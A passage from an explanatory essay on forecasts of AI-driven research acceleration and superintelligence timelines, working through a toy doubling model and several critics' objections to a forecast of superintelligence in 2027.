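Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before (1.4/1.5). If the first takes six months, the first ten take 45 months in total. Now suppose forecasters had estimated the figure of 1.5 from verifiable tasks, and each doubling makes research as a whole only 1.3 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 8% longer than the last, and the first ten take 86 months. A fairly small overestimate of the speed-up in real work can therefore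 lead forecasters to project that progress will accelerate when it will actually slow.

Lifland and colleagues include a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives within about a year. But that result applies only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, so we can't use it to determine whether that will happen.

### Objections to the November forecast

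In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but then came to doubt that AI explains most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely did expand its computing power for experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Dividing an acceleration of 1.9 by 1.24 would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else.

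He also tested the reported uplift by working out what it would imply about a company's choices. By his estimate, AI alone could explain the acceleration only if it made researchers about seven times as fast. On his assumptions, Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. That percentage is consistent with a rule that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people, since losing 98% of researchers leaves about one in 49.

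OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Because the question compares new models with GPT-5.2, it leaves out the help AI already gave at the end of 2025. That makes it a poor measure of total uplift but a reasonable one for METR's question about acceleration since October 2025. However, the answers come from another company, and researchers may find such trade-offs as hard to judge as their own productivity. Tadepalli expects the true uplift was somewhat higher.

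Tadepalli also thinks Google's recent progress counts against the November forecast. Google's newest Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on benchmarks, although its published data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI-assisted research had become decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

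Other critics question the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports doubts about whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation for access. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

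Tadepalli's remaining objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often argue that, even after AI research is automated, AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect no matter how fast the researchers are. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Lifland had argued in 2025 that an AI with superhuman research skills would learn other fields quickly because it would need very little data, but he acknowledged that the forecast lacked a thorough justification for this step.
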